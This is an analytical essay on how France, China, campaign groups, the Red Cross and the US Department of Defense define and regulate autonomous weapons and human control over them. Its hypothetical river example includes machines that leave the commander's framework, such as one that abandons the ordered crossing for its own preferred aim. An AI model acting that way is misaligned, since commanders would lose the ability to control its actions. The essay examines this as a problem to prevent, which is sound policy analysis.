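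In January 2020 France's armed forces minister asked the ministry's Defence Ethics Committee for advice. The committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one whose software can change its own rules of operation, particularly for engaging targets, beyond the framework that people have set. Such a weapon can also decide on actions without military commanders having assessed the situation.

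With a partially autonomous weapon, commanders assess the situation themselves and then assign the machine tasks such as identifying, intercepting and engaging targets, within limits of time and space. The weapon must have safeguards that prevent commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report. The word "partially" comes from the English version. The French text, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (Comité d'éthique de la défense, 2021), describes lethal weapons as "intégrant de l'autonomie" ("incorporating autonomy"), which does not suggest any particular amount.

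The committee rejected fully autonomous weapons because they would break the chain of command and give no assurance of obeying the law of armed conflict. It also thought they would conflict with a constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces, and with the honour and dignity of French soldiers. It wanted France to refuse to make, export or use them, which goes further than China's 2018 offer. It still supported research into autonomy, partly so that French forces could defend themselves against such weapons.

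Under the committee's rules for partially autonomous weapons, commanders set a framework for each mission, made up of an objective, limits of time and space, constraints, and rules of engagement. The weapon must never be able to leave this framework by itself. The chain of command must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. A weapon also may not give another weapon a mission outside the original framework.

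In the official English translation, commanders set a "target to be reached", but the French text says "objectif à atteindre", an objective, which could be as broad as denying the enemy a river crossing. An objective with limits is close to a commander's intent. The fourth machine in the river example, which makes its own plan from the order, could therefore count as partially autonomous if it stays within the order. The fifth machine could not, because it gives up the crossing to pursue something better. Mission command sets much the same limit for human subordinates.

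The French rules are harder to apply when the fourth machine changes its plan. If refugees fill the bridge and the machine adapts, it keeps the same objective and limits, but no commander has assessed the new situation. The committee would probably object, though its rule about approving new frameworks does not clearly cover this case. A framework as broad as "to destroy the enemy" would also restrict the machine very little.

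The committee also admitted that, in exceptional cases, commanders might accept a weapon that overrode its specifications, because this could bring an operational advantage. It therefore wanted the line between full and partial autonomy to rest on technical and organisational safeguards, such as certification, and not only on operators using the weapon properly.

### Evolution and the mission framework

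China's evolution criterion and the French test both concern machines that change after launch. The Chinese criterion depends on whether a machine's abilities grow beyond human expectations, and the French test on whether its rules go beyond what commanders have authorised. A drone that teaches itself to see through a new kind of camouflage might exceed its designers' expectations while staying within its authorised mission. A missile that widens its search area whenever it finds no target has learned nothing new, but it has gone beyond its authorisation unless commanders approved the wider area beforehand.

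The French test is easier to check, because commanders can write a framework down and investigators can compare it with what the weapon did. China's test depends on what people expected, which is harder to establish. China did not say whether the designer's or the operator's expectations count, and if a manufacturer announces that a system might learn anything, nothing it learns can exceed expectations. AI agents make the test even vaguer. A commenter on the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* noted that agents can pick up a method from a few examples or from their own stored notes without retraining. It is unclear whether this counts as evolution.

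Under China's proposal, evolution matters only if the weapon also has the four other characteristics. The committee's definition has just two conditions, so the learning system in the table would be fully autonomous if it could extend its own mission without commanders assessing the situation, however carefully it chose its targets. The drone group could count as fully autonomous for the same reason, since a recall command does not give a commander authority over changes she never hears about. The drones would be less likely to count under the French diplomatic position of 2019, which covers only weapons with no human control or oversight of any kind. The UN draft of 2026 is closer to the committee's test than to China's because it has a clause on changing mission parameters.

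### A ban on weapons nobody wants, or one that every power could accept

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions that states and international organisations used between 2012 and 2020. Which weapons a ban would cover depends on the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which includes all three weapons in the table. The Dutch definition of 2017 covers weapons that attack targets matching set criteria and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun. It would include the munition, and the learning system as long as it kept to its criteria, but not the drones with a recall command. China's list covers none of the three. Taddeo and Blanchard report that by August 2020 thirty states had endorsed a pre-emptive ban without agreeing on which weapons it would cover.

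Some critics group the French and Chinese definitions with the British one and share Article 36's objection that a pledge about machines that do not exist does not restrict the weapons a government is developing. Mako makes the same complaint about China, arguing that its five criteria exclude many capabilities Beijing is working on. Some of those weapons could fail to tell civilians from combatants, and requiring only "appropriate" human involvement makes it harder to say who is responsible.

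Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a member of the French committee, raises a similar objection in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*. He asks whether France is rejecting "something nobody ever wanted" and so legitimising everything else, but denies that this was the intention. He argues that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a separate category for partial autonomy focuses the debate on the weapons that matter, which are acceptable only under certain conditions. He places the Israeli Harop, the Turkish Kargu-2 and the American drone ship Sea Hunter in that category. This is a good answer if the conditions are strict and binding, but the committee's conditions are only advice to the ministry.

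Jeangène Vilmer also writes that no one wants a weapon that can set its own rules, because it would be too unpredictable to be useful. But his committee thought that states or terrorist groups might seek such weapons, and that someone could build them in the medium term.

One argument for a narrow ban is that states may find it easier to renounce a weapon before they have it, as with the British pledge. China cited the precedent of the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before those lasers were in general military use. In interviews for a journal article quoted in the forum post, Chinese delegates did not consider their definition narrow. They expected rapid progress, especially in the United States, to produce weapons without any human oversight soon. Every government also has a self-interested reason to keep its weapons under command, so a ban on weapons that escape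 command would require little sacrifice.

This argument supports the French test better than the Chinese one. A general loses command of a weapon that rewrites its own mission, whether or not it kills indiscriminately. China's test covers only weapons that also kill indiscriminately, so it exempts more capable machines that could escape a commander's control while still choosing targets well.

France's terms, "fully" and "partially" autonomous, can also be used to support a much wider ban. In 2023 a committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, used "fully autonomous" for weapons that select and kill targets without meaningful human control, and considered them already illegal. It wanted new rules for partially autonomous weapons. Under the committee's definition, a weapon could be fully autonomous even if it never altered its mission.

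### What the two governments say now

ActuIA reported that the French ministry responded to the 2021 opinion by condemning the development, use and export of weapons that can change their rules for lethal force beyond the original framework. The ethics committee's later opinion on military AI in general, written no earlier than mid-2024, extends the 2021 principle beyond weapons to AI that helps with planning. *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, published by Vie publique, holds that the form of human decision should depend on the context, including how hostile the surroundings are. Commanders should be able to vary how much a system does automatically, but their own assessment of the situation must take precedence at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. The French think tank FMES (2025) has likewise urged that the debate move beyond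 fully autonomous weapons to the roles of people and technology throughout the chain of decision.

China still supports a treaty only if states first agree on definitions. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), delivered in October, supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", after states had agreed on what the weapons are and which of them to regulate. The next month, China abstained on a UN resolution urging faster work, which 156 states backed. According to Mako, China kept its five criteria unchanged through the expert meetings of 2025.

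China's *Working paper* (November 2025) sets out its aims for the CCW's review conference a year later. China wanted a comprehensive review of the treaty, wider membership and continued expert talks on autonomous weapons. The paper does not mention a ban or a binding instrument. Neither China nor France blocked the experts' final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

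The review conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attribute the result to American and Russian opposition. China had asked for further discussion before any negotiation, so the outcome suits its stated position.

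## Article 36 and the principle of meaningful human control

Article 36, the campaign group that criticised the old British definition, bases its principle of meaningful human control on what people must do whenever a weapon attacks, whereas the British definition and China's list of characteristics start from what a machine can do. The principle would apply to an ordinary missile as well as to a machine that plans campaigns. The group is named after the article of the 1977 protocol that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

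### From the machine's abilities to the human's role

In March 2012, Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) broadened that demand, arguing that international law should oblige states to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control, and should prohibit autonomous weapons incompatible with that duty.

Article 36 was responding to British policy. The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that a drone could legally fire based on data from its own sensors, but in March 2013 a minister promised that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise and asked what kind of control it meant. Someone always sets a few parameters before launching a weapon, so if that counts as control, the promise rules out no weapon. In the June debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013),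 a minister relied on this kind of control for Britain's automatic defensive systems.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats, derive the principle from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out this kind of nominal control. The second premise also covers decision-support systems.

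*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explained why the phrase "meaningful human control" appealed to diplomats. Governments could discuss it without much technical knowledge and without predicting what computers would be able to do. They could ask instead who was responsible for an attack. Many states welcomed the idea at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, while others wanted more study.

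Article 36 had asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, but others soon began to drop the end of the phrase. UNIDIR found them using it for control over weapon systems, or over the systems' critical functions, such as selecting and attacking targets. The difference matters because a commander who can switch a weapon off has some control over it, even if she knows nothing about the attack it is about to make. Article 36 (2016) later described its phrase as a way to structure the debate, leaving states to negotiate the details.

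### What people need in order to have control

The 2013 paper listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why each target was suggested, the mission's aims and the attack's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

Article 36 accepted that one attack may cover several targets, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely consideration. In the river example, an officer might send the second machine, which matches vehicles to a target list, against three bridge-laying tanks at one in the morning, as a single attack. If another column arrives at four with refugees walking beside it, she has to consider the new situation before the machine attacks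 again. A machine left alone all night would fail this requirement even if it identified every tank correctly.

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with the weapons that armies already use. They give the example of a fighter pilot who has only seconds to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile, but in their view the pilot still has meaningful control. They propose three components:

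- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

This list does not separately require that someone be able to stop an attack after launch. Adding that requirement would exclude many ordinary missiles. Scharre had already criticised a proposed minimum standard of control in a 2014 article, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*. UNIDIR cites his observation that large numbers of uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of standards proposed in May 2014.

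Roff and Moyes include intervention among their four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. Technology is transparent, in their sense, if an operator can find out what goals and subgoals the system is pursuing. The commander of the fourth machine, which makes its own plan from her order, would want to see the subgoal "flood the far approach" before the machine opened the weir. Because Roff and Moyes treat technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into outcomes, the user's information must cover the outcome sought, the technology and the place of use.

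Article 36 defines timely intervention, one element of meaningful human control, broadly. It may come from "another system, process, or human", and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A program that halts another might therefore satisfy this element, although an identifiable person would still have to be accountable. Article 36 also wants people to exercise control before and after a war, through design, training and investigation. This does not replace control during attacks, which it treats as distinct from operational or strategic planning.

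Limits on time and area support several of these elements. An officer's knowledge of the far bank at midnight is a fair guide to an attack at half past twelve, but a poor one by four. UNIDIR points to a precedent in the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, which limits how long unanchored mines may stay active. UNIDIR also notes that a system that is predictable at sea may not be predictable in a city, and that a predictable action can still have a surprising result. In the river example, anyone who knows how the weight-triggered charge works can predict that it will fire at twenty tonnes, but not that the first vehicle to set it off will be a grain lorry. Time limits also have weaknesses, since operators might reactivate a weapon whenever its time ran out, and it would be hard to verify that a weapon out of radio contact had stopped.

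### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, proposed a different test, based on what kind of control makes people responsible for what a machine does. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the two philosophers adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. A driver who speeds through a village is responsible because he would have braked if he had seen a child, but a driver having a seizure is not, because he would not have braked for anything.

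Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, including reasons to hold back, and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and the moral weight of using it. Responsibility for the outcome can then be traced to that person.

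In the river example, the weight-triggered charge does badly on tracking because it destroys the grain lorry, although the commander ordered that civilians be spared. It does well on tracing because the engineer knew exactly how it worked and could have foreseen the lorry. The second machine also does badly on tracking when it fires on a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

Suppose refugees fill the bridge at two o'clock while the enemy is jamming the radio. Without being told to, the fourth machine holds its fire, lays smoke to slow the tanks behind the refugees, and attacks once the bridge is clear. If it waited because of the civilians, and would have fired had there been only tanks, it tracked the commander's reasons better than the simpler machines could.

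A system that follows intent well might therefore pass the tracking condition without step-by-step input from anyone. The condition depends on how well the system's behaviour matches people's reasons. An officer who approves each strike helps only if her approvals improve that match, and they may not if she is tired and has forty strikes to approve. The machine fails Article 36's test because it made several attacks during the night that needed fresh consideration, and no person considered them. The main disagreement about machines that act on intent is whether control means deciding on each attack or having one's reasons reliably carried out. Hepworth and colleagues lean towards the second view in preferring "meaningful human command".

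Tracing is harder for the fourth machine to satisfy. The commander needs to know what kinds of mistake the machine makes, though she does not have to foresee every tactic, just as Grant did not have to foresee each of Sherman's marches. If trials showed that it sometimes overlooked unstated limits, and the testers warned her, she could fairly be held responsible for the contaminated water if it opened the weir. But if even the developers could not say when it would make such a mistake, nobody would understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it, despite its good behaviour on one night.

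The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons count. A machine that responded only to its commander would carry out a massacre if the commander wanted one, so "relevant" reasons have to include moral and legal ones. The fifth machine, which abandons the crossing to end the campaign sooner, may be tracking the government's reasons at the expense of the commander's. Mission command settles this by rank, because subordinates must stay within their superior's intent. Tracking needs some similar rule, because otherwise a machine that overrules its commander for good reasons could satisfy the condition.

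Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, raised a more basic doubt in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for the CCW's 2016 meeting. She contrasted the rules in a computer program with military rules, which always need interpretation. This was a strong objection when software could not work from an order written in ordinary prose. Software now can, but an army can only partly test its interpretation, and it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it.

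### The two-tier proposals

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, called for new binding rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, report that it acted out of concern over a "loss of human control and judgement" in the use of force. It recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and that they regulate all other autonomous weapons. The regulated weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and within limits on duration, area and scale. People would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

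Under these rules, the second machine could hunt bridge-laying tanks on an empty far bank until dawn if someone supervised it, but it could not hunt soldiers crossing in boats. The fourth machine would probably be illegal even if it attacked only tanks, because its users could not predict its tactics well enough. China also proposed two tiers, but it would prohibit only weapons that have all five characteristics it lists, whereas the ICRC would ban a weapon on either of its two grounds.

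Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition that Article 36 helped to found, also want a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so the definition itself contains a control threshold. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The coalition complains that the UN talks have not addressed a ban on weapons that target people, and fears that diplomats are concentrating so much on compliance with existing law that they are losing sight of the wider reasons for human control. The UN drafts of 2024 to early 2026 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control".

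Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that in November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to move towards negotiating an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty that month. More than 100 states had argued that autonomous weapons raise entirely new challenges and so need new law, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

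### The arguments for new law and the replies

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about a responsibility gap in 2007. He considered an autonomous weapon that commits what would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the machine would make its own choices, or the commander, who sent it into battle but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense, because it cannot suffer or make amends. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control fully but are too young to bear full responsibility. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths.

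Britain and the United States reply that commanders remain responsible for the weapons they use. A commander who sends out a machine knowing that it will probably hit civilians is guilty in the same way as one who shells a village. The CCW's member states agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to machines.

This deals with reckless commanders, but not with a careful one whose well-tested machine does something nobody foresaw. Convicting her would punish her for bad luck, and acquitting her would leave nobody responsible, which is the gap that worried Sparrow. Armies already accept such gaps when a missile's guidance fails. But a machine that invents its own tactics could regularly cause unforeseen harm, and an army that keeps using it can no longer call each case an accident. The tracing condition suggests keeping a machine out of service until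 someone understands it well enough to answer for what it does. Campaigners want more. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the UN talks in March, insists that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and it considers users' functional understanding of a system a key part of that control.

Human Rights Watch objects on grounds of dignity to giving machines a power over life and death that only humans have held. On this view, killing by machine wrongs the victims even if the machine makes no mistakes, because nobody who can understand the value of a life decided to end theirs. Horowitz and Scharre note that Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, derives the need for human judgement from rights to dignity in the Geneva Conventions and elsewhere. Article 36 made the related argument that the legal rule of proportionality depends on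 people making moral judgements, because no formula can determine when civilian harm becomes excessive. It held that those judgements have value because people could choose to break the rules, and that nobody would want to deploy a machine with that freedom.

The strongest reply to the argument from dignity is that machines may kill fewer people by mistake. The United States told the CCW in 2018 that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians. Soldiers sometimes fire because they are frightened, exhausted or angry, and a machine has no need to shoot first to save itself. If a machine halved civilian deaths, anyone who rejected it for the sake of dignity would have to justify the extra deaths. Older weapons do not treat their victims with much dignity either, since a gunner who shells a map reference knows nothing about the people there.

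How often machines err in combat is an empirical question that good results on a test range do not settle. Even so, the reply weakens the dignity argument as a case against all autonomous weapons. The argument has little force against a munition that attacks an unmanned radar, but more against a weapon that targets people, a type the ICRC and the campaigners want to ban outright. The gunner at least decided to fire at that place and time, whereas such a weapon picks its victims after its operator has made the last human decision.

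**Unpredictability.** Horowitz and Scharre worry about weapons that are lawful when they work but dangerous when they fail. A failing autonomous weapon could choose many wrong targets in succession. They doubt that armies want uncontrollable weapons, but a country that fears falling behind may accept more risk. The problem grows when many weapons run the same software. A fault shared by 500 drones could cause the same error at every crossing before anyone noticed, whereas a captain who misreads an order affects only one crossing.

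Britain, Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. It already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and the 1977 protocol requires its parties to review new weapons. In March 2013 Alistair Burt, a British foreign office minister, used this argument to reject a ban on autonomous weapons. Article 36 replied that existing law does not explicitly prohibit these weapons or require meaningful human control over each attack. It also pointed out that Britain does not publish its weapon reviews, so outsiders cannot see what standard the reviewers apply.

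Part of this dispute is about what the principle adds to existing law. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools. The first sees meaningful human control as a way of designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. The second sees it as a separate requirement, so a weapon that failed it would be illegal even if it could comply with every existing rule. Someone in the first school can consistently oppose a treaty, though a written standard would still help if armies interpret the law differently. The second school needs new law, or at least an argument that the requirement is already implicit in existing law. The dignity argument belongs with the second school, since it does not depend on machines breaking any rule.

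Liu and Xu report that the United States also criticises meaningful human control as subjective and ambiguous. US policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no more precise. Scholars make the same criticism. According to the abstract of *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the term could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to solve the problem.

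UNIDIR thought a precise definition of meaningful human control might be unnecessary, because the law of war already contains undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". This is a fair answer to the claim that a vague term cannot work in a treaty, but people learn what a vague rule requires by seeing how others apply it, and armies keep most of their targeting practice secret. The ICRC's proposal reduces this problem for its second tier, because investigators could check a weapon's target list, operating area and time limit more easily than they could establish whether an officer's understanding was meaningful.

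### Public support in nine countries

Campaigners argue that public alarm about military AI is growing. The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports an online survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, conducted between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated three non-lethal and three lethal military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), with a midpoint of 4. Each group of uses ranged from advice to full autonomy. The table gives the average ratings for three of the six uses. The last column shows average agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

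| Country | Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
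| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

Fully autonomous killing was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. People also agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death alone. The two results are hard to reconcile. The wording may explain this, since the survey described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which may bring to mind a gun shooting down missiles more than a drone hunting soldiers. Respondents may also hold the principle in general but relax it when they picture an enemy attack.

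The averages probably overstate support somewhat, because they leave out people who felt unable to judge, and people who opposed lethal autonomy on principle were more likely to give no rating. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents chose "cannot assess" or a similar non-answer for all six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The researchers treat comparisons between countries as approximate, and the sample did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel.

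General opinions about AI predicted support best. With other factors held constant, each extra point of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses combined. The corresponding figure for favourable attitudes to military force was 0.17 points. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with the combined score, though it clearly predicted lower ratings for the fully autonomous weapon. Contrary to Jungherr and colleagues' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology if its rivals will have it too, but a single survey cannot test that explanation.

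## The US directive on autonomy in weapons and its revision

US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than meaningful human control. The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons by who selects their targets and requires approval from senior officials for some of them, but it prohibits none. In June 2026 the White House ordered another revision, which is now overdue.

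### Who selects the target

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, comes from the 2012 directive. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps it almost unchanged. The definition depends on what the weapon can do, not on whether it understands what it is doing, so it covers both the Harpy and a machine that plans a campaign.

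A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, suggest them to the operator, and time the shot. Most guided missiles are in this class. The third class, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, is a subset of the first. It selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it, as with the Phalanx ship's gun in automatic mode.

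The glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is only a type of target. An operator who tells a weapon to attack tanks of a certain model has not selected a target, so the weapon is autonomous.

The directive also classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select targets, but as semi-autonomous if the armed forces intend it to attack only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select its own targets may therefore count as semi-autonomous if it has no mode meant for autonomous use. Commanders may not use or modify it for that purpose without approval. This avoids the problem Britain raised in 2024, that a rule might cover a weapon whose autonomous functions were locked off. However, a software update or a change of plan can move the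 same drone from one class to the other.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. It needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially.

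The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same limited way, an exemption new in 2023;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

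The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) likewise did not extend its exemption for supervised defence to weapons that target people. Neither version of the directive forbids such weapons. An autonomous weapon designed to target soldiers can enter service if the three officials approve it, whereas the Red Cross would ban it.

The first review comes only after research, prototyping and initial experiments. But a prototype that troops use in real operations counts as fielded, so calling a weapon experimental does not exempt it from the second review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive either review if the military need is urgent. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version drops that exception from its waiver clause, although a separate clause still requires the armed services to check that each weapon is lawful.

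Every weapon covered by the directive, exempt or not, must be tested. Testers must show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must also show that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended (the 2012 text mentioned only time) and that, if it can't, it breaks off or asks an operator before continuing. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody designed or anticipated. For weapons that use AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram them. If engineers change the software after the first round of operational testing, they must test each new operating state.

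These duties suit a machine with a short list of behaviours. In the river example, testers could try the third machine's four tactics in all 24 possible sequences. The fourth machine writes a new plan for every order, so testers could only sample situations and estimate how it would behave in others. The department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, also require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. "Carry out the commander's intent" fits that requirement poorly unless someone narrows it to certain kinds of operation.

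### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

Michael Horowitz, who had written with Scharre about meaningful human control, later ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) explains that the directive deliberately omits the phrase "human in the loop". It requires someone accountable for the use of force to make an informed decision beforehand, but does not require a person to approve each strike. He would drop talk of loops altogether because it suggests continuous supervision, which even ordinary weapons lack.

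Horowitz writes that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing weapons don't meet. Nobody can steer an unguided shell after firing it, and many guided missiles can't be recalled after launch. The American term, "judgement", concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

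Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can override it afterwards. He argues that both people have exercised judgement, as they would with today's radar-guided missiles, and that the only difference is a more capable seeker.

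The comparison is convincing for a short flight through airspace where the operator knows the enemy is. It weakens as the weapon searches for longer and over a larger area, because the person who launched it knows less about what it will hit. Horowitz partly allows for this. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomous weapons easier to justify in "cleaner" surroundings, and he expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight than an aircraft attacking bombers, but the directive itself contains no scale linking oversight to surroundings.

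### Does setting the intent select the target?

Under the 2023 glossary, a commander who states only an intent has usually not selected a target. The order "Deny the enemy this crossing until dawn" gives a purpose, a place and an end time, but identifies no vehicle or formation. Even an order to attack a certain model of tank would be too general to count as selecting a target, and a purpose is more general than that. A machine that works out what to attack from a stated intent is therefore autonomous.

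The answer changes if the order names a particular formation. A commander might order the fourth machine to destroy the tank company now waiting on the far approach, leaving every other decision to the machine. Because she has selected a specific target group, the machine could count as semi-autonomous even though it plans the whole attack.

| Machine in the river example | Probable class under the 2023 directive | Senior review |
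|---|---|---|
| 1. Charge that fires at twenty tonnes | Outside the directive, if it counts as a mine | No |
| 2. Target list inside a box | Autonomous, because a vehicle type is not a specific group | Yes |
| 3. Choice among approved tactics | Semi-autonomous if an officer picked the column to attack, otherwise autonomous | Only if autonomous |
| 4. Plan made from the order | Semi-autonomous if an officer selects every target, otherwise autonomous | Only if autonomous |
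| 5. Change to the campaign's aims | Same as the fourth machine | Only if autonomous |

Stating an intent can still count as exercising judgement. Horowitz imagines a commander authorising an uncrewed combat aircraft to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The aircraft launches missiles once it has identified the bombers. In Horowitz's view, the commander has supplied the human judgement and is accountable for the result. But the commander has specified only a type of target, so the aircraft selects the individual bombers. American policy thus allows a commander to exercise appropriate judgement over an attack without deciding, or even knowing, what the weapon will hit. Article 36 wants to keep that judgement together with decisions about targets.

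The directive uses commander's intent mainly to define failure. An "unintended engagement" includes using force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets, and civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. This definition guards more against hitting the wrong target than against pursuing the wrong purpose. It would cover a machine that shells the refugees on the bridge, but it might not cover the fifth machine, which gives up the crossing to trap the enemy on the near bank, because the tanks it destroys there are still enemy tanks. The limit on area might stop that machine.

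A larger gap appears when the fourth machine submits every strike to an officer for approval. The directive lets semi-autonomous weapons suggest targets as long as an operator decides which to select, so the officer's approval would probably make the machine semi-autonomous and exempt it from the senior review. The reviewing officials would then never examine how it turns orders into plans, the part of its work that the officer can least easily check.

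### Gaps in the definitions

In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis for the law and policy site Just Security, Noah Tan shows how a semi-autonomous attack can become autonomous. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the attack then violates the law of armed conflict, it is also unclear how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

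The glossary suggests that drones able to recognise the same tanks are still attacking the group the commander selected, while drones that attack any tank they find nearby are selecting by type and have become autonomous. This distinction is hard to apply because a drone may be unable to tell one tank from another of the same model. The 2012 directive partly addressed the problem by requiring that, when communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be unable to choose targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 text no longer states this requirement and relies on the general definitions instead.

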